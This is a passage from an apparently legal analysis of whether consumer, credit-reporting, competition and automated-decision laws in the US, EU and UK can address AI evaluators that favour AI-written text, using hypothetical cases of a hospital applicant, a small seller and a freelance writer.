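The FTC is now more worried about companies that correct AI bias than about companies that ignore it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to explain, within 90 days, when its deception rules override state laws that require changes to "the truthful outputs of AI models". In July 2026, almost four months late, the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement under which an AI company could be deceiving consumers if it distorts its system's outputs for undisclosed ideological purposes. In its announcement, the agency criticised Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act for appearing to "coerce" companies into doing this. The commissioners approved the proposal 2–0.

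The comment period for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on July 31, and no final version appears to be public. Even a final statement would only explain how the agency reads Section 5, and courts could disagree.

Many commenters already criticize the FTC's proposed statement on AI bias, especially its treatment of state law. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, notes that Section 5 doesn't by its terms override any state law, and the International Center for Law & Economics thinks the proposal discusses the subject so briefly that it may mislead courts. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* finds that the proposal makes no meaningful case for overriding state laws but takes a fairly aggressive view of what counts as deception.

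That aggressive view could help people who write without AI. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) describes the theory as covering outputs distorted toward undisclosed objectives and away from those users request or reasonably expect. A shopper who asks for a reliable machine under a certain price reasonably expects the assistant to compare reliability and price. If it chooses based on prose style instead, its output departs from the request in this way.

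But AI–AI bias isn't anyone's objective. The FTC's proposed policy statement distinguishes deliberate steering from "hallucinations", false statements that a model produces because of technical limits. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) explains that hallucinations alone don't raise Section 5 concerns under the proposal. A developer would argue that an accidental preference for AI prose belongs in the same category. That defence is harder to make once the developer has measured the preference, decided not to fix it and continued to advertise neutral recommendations.

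The proposal might discourage vendors from correcting a bias against human-written text. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* argues that the FTC treats any attempt to remove bias as a loss of accuracy. A vendor that raised the scores of letters written without AI might fear that the FTC would see its adjustment the same way. It could reasonably answer that the adjustment makes the score a better guide to the candidate and has no ideological purpose. It could also tell its customers about the adjustment, since Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* identifies clear, prominent and persistent disclosure as a way to comply.

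An FTC with these priorities is unlikely to bring a case that resembles disparate impact, but it might be more open to one about a shopping assistant that ignores its user's request. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (Bolt, 2026) reports the chair's September 2026 warning that the people behind an AI system, not the system, would be held accountable for what it does. The warning concerned AI that gets out of control, but a vendor that blamed its model for a biased ranking could expect a similar reply.

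### Are applicant scores consumer reports?

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gives individuals rights they can enforce themselves. Congress wrote it mainly for companies that collect information about people's debts and sell it to lenders, but it also covers reports employers use in hiring, such as background checks. Two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, want a court to apply it to AI scores. Their complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026), also relies on a California law about investigative reports and the state's Unfair Competition Law.

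Eightfold sells software that ranks job candidates for large employers, including Microsoft and Chevron. The plaintiffs say that it gathers data from sources such as social media profiles (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants*) and labels people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before a human reads their applications (Akin Gump, 2026, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*). They argue that the resulting "Match Score" is a consumer report (ZwillGen, 2026, *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA*).

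The Fair Credit Reporting Act defines a consumer report as a communication from a consumer reporting agency about someone's character, reputation, personal characteristics or similar matters, for use in decisions about credit, insurance or employment. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people, for a fee, to supply such reports to others. The word "evaluates" helps the plaintiffs because the software evaluates people. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took their side in 2024 guidance on hiring scores but withdrew the guidance in 2025.

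MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports that Eightfold argued in its April motion that it makes software, which employers build into their own systems to analyse information that applicants themselves provide. This argument would be stronger against the hospital's applicant than against Kistler. The hospital's software scores only a letter that the applicant sent, with no data from elsewhere, so the applicant would have to rely on the word "evaluates" alone.

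If the Act did apply, it would give the applicant these rights.

| Duty | Who has it | Use to someone who wrote unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Tell applicants about the report in a separate document and get written permission | Hospital | They learn that a vendor will score them |
| Provide a copy of the report before rejecting them | Hospital | They see the 5.5 while there is still time to object |
| Name the agency that supplied the report | Hospital | They know which vendor to question |
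| Follow reasonable procedures for maximum possible accuracy | Vendor | Uncertain, because a low score may not be "inaccurate" |
| Investigate a dispute, usually within 30 days | Vendor | Useful if the software misread a fact |

Notice would help the applicant most, because they could then ask a recruiter to read the letter, or have a chatbot rewrite it and ask for a new score. A large difference between the two scores would be the first real evidence of bias in that product. Getting the information from the vendor could be harder, because the Act lets agencies withhold "risk scores or predictors" when people ask for their files, and the vendor would argue that a score out of ten is a predictor. The hospital's duty to provide a copy of the report has no such exception.

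The right to accuracy would be of limited help because courts generally look for a factual error, such as someone else's criminal record in the applicant's file. The evaluator did give the letter 5.5, and whether it deserved more is a matter of opinion. The applicant could argue that a score sold as a measure of fit is inaccurate if it changes with the writing tool, but that would require courts to extend existing cases.

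If a company wilfully violates someone's rights under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, that person can claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving a financial loss, plus possible punitive damages. For 15,000 applicants, the claims would total between $1.5 million and $15 million before any punitive damages. However, the Supreme Court held in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007) that a company doesn't act wilfully if it follows a reasonable reading of an unclear law. Vendors can use that defence until a court decides whether AI scores are consumer reports.

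Kistler and Bhaumik sued Eightfold in California state court on January 20, 2026, and the case is now in federal court in California. Mills (2026) wrote in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that the case's legal theory was still being tested as of October 1. No ruling on Eightfold's motion appears to be public.

### Consumer law in Europe

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 protects only consumers, and only in connection with products that a business promotes, sells or supplies to them. The hospital's applicant can't use it because a job application doesn't qualify. The seller of sewing machines can't use it either, because the seller is a business, though separate ranking rules protect business users of online platforms. That leaves the shopper as the only likely claimant.

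Under the directive's general test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of "professional diligence", the skill and care people can reasonably expect from an honest business, and is likely to distort an average consumer's decisions substantially. An online shop that never tested whether its assistant favours AI-written descriptions might fall short of this diligence, especially as the problem becomes better known. The shopper would establish the distortion by showing that the assistant led people to buy machines they would otherwise have passed over.

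A claim that the shop misled its customers is simpler. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), an Austrian travel agency advertised that certain hotels were available only through its brochure. It had contracts promising this, but the hotels had broken them. The EU's Court of Justice held that a misleading statement is unfair even if the business took proper care. A shop that sincerely described its assistant as "impartial" could therefore be liable if the assistant wasn't.

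Leaving out information can also be misleading if an average consumer needs it to make an informed decision. An amendment that took effect in 2022 applies this to rankings. A business that lets consumers search for products from different sellers must tell them the main parameters that determine the ranking and how important each one is. The rule covers searches by "keyword, phrase or other input", which is broad enough to include a question to a shopping assistant. The rule exempts online search engines, which have disclosure duties under other rules, so a chatbot that searches the whole web might fall outside it.

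It is unclear whether an accidental preference for AI prose counts as a parameter, since nobody chose it and the company may not know it exists. The directive doesn't require companies to explain in detail how their algorithms work. The shop could truthfully list "price, customer ratings and product description", and the shopper would not know that a description ranks higher if AI wrote it.

Under the directive, a shopper who proved an unfair practice could get compensation and, where appropriate, a lower price or an end to the contract. Few people would bring a claim over a sewing machine that cost $15 too much, but consumer organisations can bring collective claims and national authorities can impose fines. For large cross-border infringements, the maximum fine is at least 4 percent of a company's turnover in the countries concerned. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would add to the EU's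 rules. In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 contains similar rules on diligence and misleading omissions. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover under that Act without first going to court.

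## Competition law: when a model favors its maker's text

The seller of sewing machines mostly falls outside consumer law because it is a business. Competition law deals largely with harm to businesses, and its claims don't require a protected ground. Its concept of self-preferencing also sounds much like a model's self-preference. But competition law treats a preference for text from the developer's own tools very differently from a preference for AI text from any developer, and the experiments give much better evidence of a preference for AI text in general.

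### An evaluator that favors all AI text equally

Suppose a developer, Firm A, sells both the model that scores the hospital's letters and a writing assistant for applicants. Firms B and C sell competing assistants. An unaided letter scores 5.5, and a letter from any of the three assistants scores 6.3. The applicant who wrote unaided loses the interview, but Firms B and C are not harmed, because their customers gain the same 0.8 points as Firm A's. All three firms probably sell more subscriptions.

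Now suppose that letters from Firm A's assistant score 6.3 and letters from Firm B's and Firm C's score 5.7. The cut-off is six, so customers of Firms B and C fail along with the unaided applicant. Once those customers find out why, they have a reason to switch to Firm A. This does resemble self-preferencing, because Firm A's position in one market helps it take business from its competitors in another.

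Firm A might profit from the general preference too. If it has 60 percent of the market for AI writing tools, it can expect to gain roughly 60 percent of the people who start using one because of the bias. Firm A therefore has a motive to leave the bias alone, but the bias doesn't harm any other AI company. The only competitors it could push out are people who write for a living without AI.

Showing that many developers' models share the preference also doesn't help a claimant. Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, and developers don't make one just because their models picked up similar preferences from similar data. EU law recognises "collective dominance", but only where firms act on the market as a single entity.

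### What a competing toolmaker would have to prove

Firm B's case against Firm A would have five parts.

1. Firm A supplies both a writing tool and the evaluator.
2. It has market power in one of those markets, most plausibly the one for evaluators.
3. The evaluator's preference shifts demand toward Firm A's writing tool.
4. The shift shuts out competing toolmakers, or is likely to.
5. No efficiency justifies the preference.

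Several companies supply AI used by both job applicants and recruiters. OpenAI sells ChatGPT to applicants and models to recruiting-software vendors such as Talenteria. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, offers AI writing help to job seekers and an AI assistant to recruiters. No published test appears to show that LinkedIn's recruiting tool favors text from its writing tool, but a regulator would find it easier to investigate one company that offers both tools than a case involving an independent vendor.

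Market power is harder to prove, because a hospital that distrusted one developer's scores could ask its vendor to use another's model. Firm B would argue for a narrow market, such as models for screening job applications, and Firm A for one that includes every general-purpose model, where it has several strong competitors.

Whether demand shifts depends partly on Firm A's market share. Suppose its writing tool raises an applicant's chance of passing by four percentage points at employers that use its evaluator, and makes no difference elsewhere. The tool then raises an applicant's chance by an average of 1.2 points if Firm A's models screen 30 percent of applications, and 3.6 points if they screen 90 percent. Even at 90 percent, applicants would have to know which model employers use for demand to shift, and few do.

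The evidence that models favor their own text over other AI text is weak and uneven. When evaluators saw both the CV and the letter, Pagan and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini scored its own letters 0.19 points above its average for the same candidate. But the nine evaluators together scored those letters 0.12 points above average, so only about 0.07 points of that advantage looks like favoritism. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its own letters no advantage. DeepSeek V3.2 gave its largest boost to letters from GPT-5, a competitor's model.

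Firm B's best evidence would come from tests with the letter alone. Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked its own letters about two places above the middle of a field of 11, and it ranked letters by Google's earlier Gemini 3 Flash nearly as high. This looks like a preference for its maker's text, although other developers' evaluators also favored both models' letters.

A model's preference for its maker's text falls far short of shutting competitors out. In head-to-head comparisons that excluded evaluators' judgments of their own work, models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek took the top three places, with win rates between 54 and 56 percent. Self-preference can't explain the low scores of the small laptop models, because evaluators from every developer rated them low.

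Firm A would defend the preference as a by-product of quality. It would say that it trained both products on the same idea of a good letter, and that a letter closely matching the job advertisement deserves a good score. That could justify the points that other developers' evaluators would also give, but not the extra points that only Firm A's evaluator gives. Firm A would also have to explain why it didn't use a panel of models, which reduced the bias in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Pagan and colleagues advise employers to take a simpler precaution and keep the tool that helps write applications separate from the one that screens them.

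### Monopolization and tying in the United States

Under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, a firm monopolizes a market if it has monopoly power and gained or kept it by something other than a better product, business skill or luck. Firm A's power would be in the market for evaluators, but Firm B's losses are in the market for writing tools. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court said that using a monopoly in one market to get ahead in another violates Section 2 only if there is a dangerous probability of monopolizing the second market. With three developers' models so closely matched at the top, that probability looks low.

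American courts are also reluctant to second-guess product design. In *Allied Orthopedic v. Tyco* (2010), Tyco, which made blood-oxygen monitors and the sensors that plug into them, had introduced a system that didn't work with other firms' cheaper sensors. A federal appeals court found no violation because the new design was a real improvement. If complete incompatibility can be lawful, a difference of a few tenths of a point probably is too. Firm B could answer that Tyco's customers got a better sensor, while nobody benefits from an evaluator's bias toward its own phrasing.

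Tying is a separate theory, which applies when a firm sells one product only to customers who also take another, or who agree not to buy the other elsewhere. In the leading case, *Jefferson Parish v. Hyde* (1984), a hospital required surgical patients to use one firm of anesthesiologists, and a doctor it had turned away sued. The Supreme Court agreed that surgery and anesthesia were separate products but found no unlawful tie under its strictest rule. About 70 percent of the area's patients went to other hospitals, so this one lacked the power to force patients to accept its anesthesiologists.

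An evaluator's preference for its maker's text doesn't fit the pattern of tying. The hospital buys the evaluator and the applicant buys the writing tool, and neither contract requires the other purchase. An applicant who uses Firm B's tool can still apply, though with a worse chance. Firm A would come closer to tying if it sold screening software that accepted only letters written in its own editor. Even then, a court would have to extend the doctrine to cover two different buyers.

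The FTC has somewhat more freedom, because Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair methods of competition," including some conduct that the Sherman Act doesn't cover. In a 2022 policy statement, the agency said that a method of competition is something a firm does, as opposed to a market condition it didn't create. Firm A trained the model, but it could argue that the preference was an accident of training and not a way of competing.

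The FTC's record on rankings isn't encouraging for Firm B either. In January 2013 it closed an investigation into whether Google unfairly promoted its own specialised services in search results. It concluded that Google had mainly been trying to improve its results and that any harm to competitors was incidental. The European Commission imposed a record fine for much the same conduct.

### Europe after *Google Shopping*

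Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits a dominant firm from abusing its position. UK competition law has a nearly identical rule. The Court of Justice of the EU's *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024) states that a dominant firm does not necessarily abuse its position by treating its own products better than its competitors'. Stibbe's *Google Shopping* concludes that each case therefore needs its own analysis of the conduct, the market and the effects.

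Google had shown its own comparison-shopping results in boxes with pictures, while its algorithms could push competing services down among the plain blue links. The Court of Justice of the EU accepted three facts about the market that made this abusive:

- Comparison services depended heavily on visitors from Google, and losing those visitors made a service less useful to shoppers and merchants.
- Users mostly looked at the first three to five results and assumed that the most visible ones were the most relevant.
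- Competing services couldn't replace the lost visitors from other sources, such as advertisements or apps.

Firm B would have trouble matching these facts, because toolmakers find customers through advertising, app stores and word of mouth, not through the hospital's screening software. The closest parallel is that recruiters may trust a high score much as searchers trust a high position in the results. The evidence also has to concern the right market. A lower court had already annulled part of the Commission's decision because the Commission hadn't shown even potential harm to competition in general search.

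Google also exempted its own service from the algorithms that demoted its rivals. The Commission ordered it to use the same processes and methods for its rivals' services as for its own. An evaluator that applies the same instructions to every letter arguably does this already, even though the model itself has a preference. Firm B would have to argue that equal treatment requires more than an identical procedure. That argument is reasonable, because a uniform rule can already count as indirect discrimination under European law, but *Google Shopping* doesn't establish it.

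Another difference is that Google's own shopping service appeared in the rankings it produced, while the hospital's evaluator ranks applicants, not writing tools like Firm A's. A case about Amazon is closer. The European Commission was concerned that Amazon's rules for choosing the "Buy Box", the most prominent offer on a product page, favored its own retail business and independent sellers who paid for its delivery service. In 2022 Amazon promised to treat all sellers equally when choosing that offer. The Commission accepted the promise without deciding whether Amazon had broken the law, so the case indicates how the Commission thinks but isn't a precedent. It still suggests that a firm can favor itself by favoring the customers of its other products.

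Firm B must then show that Firm A's conduct could exclude a competitor as efficient as Firm A. A toolmaker would qualify if recruiters liked its letters as much as Firm A's and it charged a similar price. A toolmaker whose letters are worse might not, because competition law lets less attractive products fail.

### Do AI assistants fall under the Digital Markets Act?

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022 avoids most of these disputes by giving the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, a list of duties. Article 6(5) forbids gatekeepers from ranking their own products and services above similar ones from other firms, and nobody has to prove dominance or harm to competition. The Act's definition of ranking covers answers that present only one result, such as an assistant's recommendation of a single sewing machine.

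However, the duty applies only to services that the European Commission has designated. In April, the Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) listed 23 of them from seven companies, including Google Search, Amazon Marketplace and LinkedIn, but no AI assistant. The Commission decided that the Act didn't need amending and said it would assess whether some AI services count as "virtual assistants", a category already in the Act. *AI assistants face EU review for possible ‘gatekeeper’ designation* (Crofts, 2026) reports that by June the Commission was reviewing assistants from companies including Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and that large companies were giving it their user numbers. The Commission doesn't appear to have designated any assistant since.

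OpenAI may also become a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) through ChatGPT's search function. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think that gatekeeper status "no longer looks far-fetched", because the DMA also covers search engines. The usual DMA thresholds include 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users there. But a service normally has to meet the user thresholds for three years running, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search function only in late 2024. The Commission can designate a service sooner after a market investigation.

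Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* argues that the DMA applies when a gatekeeper builds AI into a designated service, so the assistant doesn't need its own designation. The Commission says it already monitors such tools. The DMA can therefore reach AI answers inside Google Search, but it may not reach a separate chatbot. A white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics warns that the Act could become outdated quickly because legislators designed it before AI systems began to act as intermediaries.

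Even a designated assistant might not breach the main rule in Article 6(5) by favoring AI prose. If Google's AI recommends the rival's sewing machine because Gemini wrote the listing, the machine still isn't Google's product. The seller has a stronger argument under the article's second sentence, which requires gatekeepers to rank on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions. A preference for AI prose, whichever company's model wrote it, could breach that requirement if courts apply it to differences between independent sellers and not only between the gatekeeper and everyone else.

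The Digital Services Act could at least help researchers gather evidence. From January 2027, approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI if they are studying "systemic risks", such as threats to media pluralism. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect such studies to cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. A study of whether it cites AI-written articles more often than human-written ones might qualify if the articles are news, but probably not if they are about consumer products such as sewing machines.

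### The UK's fair ranking rule

Under the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give "strategic market status" in a digital activity to a company that has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance in that activity. The CMA can then write rules specific to that company. The CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* records that it gave Google this status in general search in October 2025.

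On June 17, 2026, the CMA ordered Google to rank unpaid search results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. The order covers AI features in search, according to the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026). Google has six months to comply (SCL's *CMA announces further action on Google search services in UK*), until mid-December.

This rule fits the seller's complaint better than anything in antitrust law, because it doesn't depend on Google favoring its own products. If the seller's plain listing disappeared from Google's AI answers while AI-written listings for the same machine stayed, the seller could argue that prose style isn't an objective criterion for recommending a sewing machine. Google would answer that its model applies the same criteria to every page and that clear writing helps users. There appears to be no decision on this point.

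Google also has to explain how it ranks results and give businesses sufficient notice of changes. The CMA's notice defines an "actionable change" as a change to Google's ranking "criteria, policies or procedures". A new model could change which listings rank highest without anyone at Google rewriting a policy, so it matters whether switching models counts as a change in criteria.

Steptoe's *The tiger awakes* points out that affected companies can enforce these requirements themselves. But the requirements apply only to Google's search service. The CMA left the separate Gemini assistant out of the 2025 designation, and no similar requirements apply to ChatGPT or the hospital's software.

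### Telling sellers how the ranking works

The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 covers far more companies, but it mainly requires disclosure. Online marketplaces and search engines must tell businesses much the same things about their ranking parameters that EU consumer law requires them to tell shoppers, and they must also explain any advantages they give their own goods. A marketplace that knows its assistant favors AI-written descriptions might have to tell sellers, who could then rewrite their listings or leave.

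For years hardly anyone enforced the regulation. BDK Advokati's *P2B Regulation has teeth* describes two recent exceptions. In November 2025 the Italian regulator ordered Refurbed, an Austrian marketplace for refurbished goods, to change its terms and conditions. Booking changed its terms by January 2026 to meet a French regulator's deadline.

That same November, the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Kennedys' *Repeals effected by the Digital Omnibus Regulation proposal* presents the package's repeals as consolidation rather than a loss of protection. The Digital Services Act requires most online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommendation systems, so sellers on large marketplaces would keep a similar right. But small platforms are exempt from that duty, and it doesn't cover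 search engines in the same way.

The DMA takes its definitions of services such as search engines from the 2019 regulation, so Göhsl (2026) argues in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* that legislators would have to renegotiate the DMA before repealing the regulation. Göhsl thinks they should also adapt the DMA to AI when they do. The Commission, by contrast, thinks the DMA needs no amendment. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the Omnibus on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026)), and the next stage is negotiation with the European Parliament. The 2019 regulation stays in force in the meantime.

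### Where intent matters

AI–AI bias is almost certainly unintentional, so rules that require intent are of little use against it. Most competition rules don't require intent, but some do.

| Rule | Intent | Effect | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolization (US) | Not required, but can help show the likely effect | Harm to competition | Government, injured competitors and customers |
| Attempted monopolization (US) | Specific intent to monopolize | Dangerous probability of success | The same |
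| Tying (US) | Not required | More than trivial sales of the second product | The same |
| Unfair methods of competition (US) | Disputed | Tendency to harm competition | FTC only |
| Abuse of dominance (EU) | Not required for a breach | Potential exclusion of equally efficient competitors | Regulators, and anyone the abuse harmed |
| DMA, Article 6(5) | Not required for a breach | Worse ranking is enough | Commission, and businesses in national courts |
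| Fair ranking (UK) | Not required | Breach of the rule is enough | CMA and affected companies |

The dispute over the FTC's power goes back to a 1984 case about makers of lead additives for petrol. A federal appeals court held that, when there is no agreement between firms, the FTC must show either an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of a legitimate business reason. Firm A's preference is accidental, so the FTC would have to show that it lacks a legitimate business reason.

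Under both EU competition law and the DMA, the European Commission can order a firm to stop an accidental violation, but it can impose a fine only if the firm acted intentionally or negligently. A developer that didn't know about the bias might therefore escape a fine, but this would be much harder for one that had measured the bias and stayed silent because the bias helped it sell more subscriptions. In an American court, that developer's internal emails could also support a claim of attempted monopolization.

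### Who has a claim

A competing toolmaker has the clearest claim and the most reason to bring it. If Firm B lost 10,000 subscribers paying $15 a month because of the preference, it would lose $1.8 million in a year. American antitrust law triples damages, so it could recover $5.4 million. Regulators can also act quickly when one AI company obstructs another. In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to keep WhatsApp open to competing chatbots for free while it investigates the company (Digital Journal, *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free*, 2026).

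The hospital's applicant, who wrote unaided, neither competes with Firm A or Firm B nor buys from them. In *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), the US Supreme Court limited damages to losses that result from the harm to competition. EU law is less strict. In *Otis* (2019), the Court of Justice allowed a public body to claim losses from a cartel of lift makers even though it neither bought nor sold lifts. But the applicant would still have to show that the abuse caused the rejection. If Firm B won and Firm A's evaluator began to treat all writing tools alike, the unaided letter would still score 5.5. An applicant who paid too much for Firm A's tool because it had no serious competitor would have a better claim than one who refused to use any tool.

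The small seller's position depends on who runs the assistant and what it favors. If a marketplace sells its own sewing machines and its assistant favors them, the seller is a direct competitor and this is ordinary self-preferencing. If the assistant favors listings written with the marketplace's paid writing tool, the seller is a customer under pressure to buy a second service, as in the Buy Box case. But if an independent chatbot favors AI-written text, its operator gains nothing from the seller's loss, and antitrust law offers the seller little help. The seller would have to rely on ranking rules, where they apply.

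A freelance writer who composes cover letters without AI is the hardest case, because a general preference for AI text harms only this person as a competitor. Freelancers and chatbot makers both sell help with writing. If Firm A had market power in evaluators, its evaluators' general preference for AI text would shift work from freelancers to chatbot makers, including Firm A. The freelancer, unlike the applicant, could therefore meet the requirement of competing in the affected market.

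Firm A would reply that customers choose chatbots because they're cheaper. A freelancer who charges $80 for a letter isn't obviously as efficient as a tool that produces one for a few cents, and competition law doesn't protect firms from cheaper technology. The freelancer would answer that efficiency includes quality. If recruiters think the $80 letter is better but the evaluator scores it lower, the freelancer is losing because of the evaluator, not because of what employers want. To prove this, the freelancer would need blind ratings from recruiters, scores from the actual software, and evidence of Firm A's market power. Few cover-letter writers could afford that, though an association of writers might.

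## Laws on automated decisions that need no protected ground

Laws on automated decisions regulate how an organisation uses software to judge people, so the hospital's applicant can use them without belonging to a protected group, competing with an AI company or buying anything. Several of these laws cover the hospital's letter scores. None mentions whether applicants write their own letters, so the applicant has to argue that a more general duty covers authorship.

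| Law | Applies to hiring tools from | Most useful duty | Where authorship might fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | December 2027 | Vendors must test on representative data | Test data, risks to fundamental rights |
| GDPR | May 2018 | Employers must let people contest automated rejections | Fairness, explanation of the score |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | July 2023 | Employers must get a yearly bias audit | Nowhere |
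| Colorado's SB 26-189 | January 2027 | Employers must explain rejections and offer human review | The tool's known limitations |
| California's privacy rules | January 2027 | Employers must give notice and access | Whether the tool works as intended |
| Texas's AI law | January 2026 | Nobody may use AI to discriminate on purpose | Nowhere |

### The EU AI Act after the 2026 delay

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including hiring tools, were due to start on August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect, amending the Act to postpone them. Vendors and employers now have until December 2, 2027, according to National Law Review. This amendment is the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is separate from the wider Digital Omnibus that the EU is still negotiating.

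Some tools may avoid the Act's duties for longer, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment clarifies the scope of this grace period. A vendor could release letter-scoring software in November 2027 and claim the exemption. If the vendor later switched to a new model, the same letters could get different scores, but it is unclear whether the switch would count as a significant design change.

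Once the duties apply, Article 10, in the text published by the European Commission, requires vendors to check their data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law already prohibits. The reference to prohibited discrimination doesn't help the applicant, because authorship isn't a protected ground, but the reference to fundamental rights is broader. The EU Charter protects the right to engage in work, and its list of discrimination grounds is open-ended, so the applicant could argue that software which keeps people out of jobs for an irrelevant reason harms their rights. No court appears to have ruled on this, and a cautious vendor will probably check only for the kinds of bias that could get it sued.

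The duty also concerns data more than results. Van Bekkum (2024) describes it as an obligation to examine training, validation and testing datasets. A vendor that buys access to another company's model has no training data of its own, and for firms that don't train a model, Article 10 covers only test data. But test data must be representative and reflect the "behavioural" setting in which the tool will operate. Since some applicants use chatbots and others don't, a test set with only one kind of letter arguably fails this requirement. Even a mixed set would reveal the bias only if the vendor recorded whether a person or a chatbot wrote each letter and compared the two groups' scores.

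The amendment makes some bias testing easier by extending the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The change matters for sensitive data such as ethnicity or health. How someone wrote a cover letter isn't normally sensitive data, so privacy law was never the main reason vendors didn't test for AI–AI bias.

### A hook for audits by writing model

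High-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements, before they go on sale. Pagan and colleagues say this could provide a basis for requiring audits that compare applications' scores according to which model wrote them, though they note that current guidance doesn't address the issue. They think such monitoring is practical because the preferences they found come mostly from a manageable set of measurable features, such as readability.

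The Act does provide a basis for addressing bias against human-written text, but a weak one. Vendors of hiring tools assess their own products, with no outside inspector, so they will probably leave authorship out unless regulators or technical standards require it. The Commission could ask for it in guidance, because the Act already requires vendors to manage reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights. But an audit that copied the design used by Pagan and colleagues would only compare letters from different AI models. It would detect a penalty for letters from a small model run on a laptop, but it would miss a penalty for letters written without AI unless the auditors included those too.

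Another part of the Act could help auditors tell AI-generated letters from human-written ones. Companies whose systems generate text must give it a machine-readable mark showing that it is AI-generated. For systems on the market before August 2026, this duty began on December 2, 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. A hospital could use the marks to compare the scores of marked and unmarked letters. The comparison would be rough, because a mark may not survive copying or rewriting, and the Act exempts tools that only assist with standard editing.

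### What the AI Act would give the applicant

The Act requires the hospital to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system and to assign trained people to oversee it. These overseers must be able to override the system, but the Act doesn't require them to read every rejected letter. An overseer who looks only at the candidates who passed would never see the applicant's score of 5.5.

Vendors must also design their tools to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and state that level in the instructions. These duties would help the applicant if accuracy meant how well a tool predicts who will be a good clerk. But a vendor might instead measure how often its software agrees with another model or with its own earlier scores. A tool could do well on either measure while consistently marking down human-written text.

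A rejected applicant can ask the hospital for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that significantly affect people in a way they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The hospital could truthfully answer that the software scored the letter 5.5 and the threshold was 6, but that wouldn't explain the score.

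The assessment that some employers must make before using a high-risk system may be more useful. Public bodies, and private firms that provide public services, have to identify the groups their use of the system is likely to affect and the specific risks to those groups. Most European hospitals would probably have to do this. The groups don't have to share a protected ground, so a hospital could list people who write without AI, but it would do so only if it already knew about the problem. An applicant who thinks the hospital ignored the risk can complain to a regulator but can't claim compensation under the Act.

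### Contesting a score under the GDPR

The GDPR is already in force, and its Article 22, which covers decisions made without human involvement, fits the applicant's rejection well. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment as an example, and the hospital's software rejects letters before a recruiter opens them.

An employer might try to avoid Article 22 by having a recruiter click "reject" on every low score. The Court of Justice made this harder in *SCHUFA* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a lender turned her down because of the score. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, the recruitment vendor may be making a decision when it scores a letter, even if its contract with the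 hospital calls it a mere processor.

The hospital can automate the decision if the law authorises it, if the applicant explicitly consents, or if automation is necessary for entering into a contract. EU data protection authorities have accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need automation to draw up a shortlist, but the hospital had only several hundred, which a recruiter could read in a few days. The Commission's pending Digital Omnibus proposal would allow automation under the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision, which would help the hospital.

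Under the contract and consent exceptions, the applicant still has the right to obtain human intervention and contest the result. The UK kept these safeguards when it loosened its rules in 2025.

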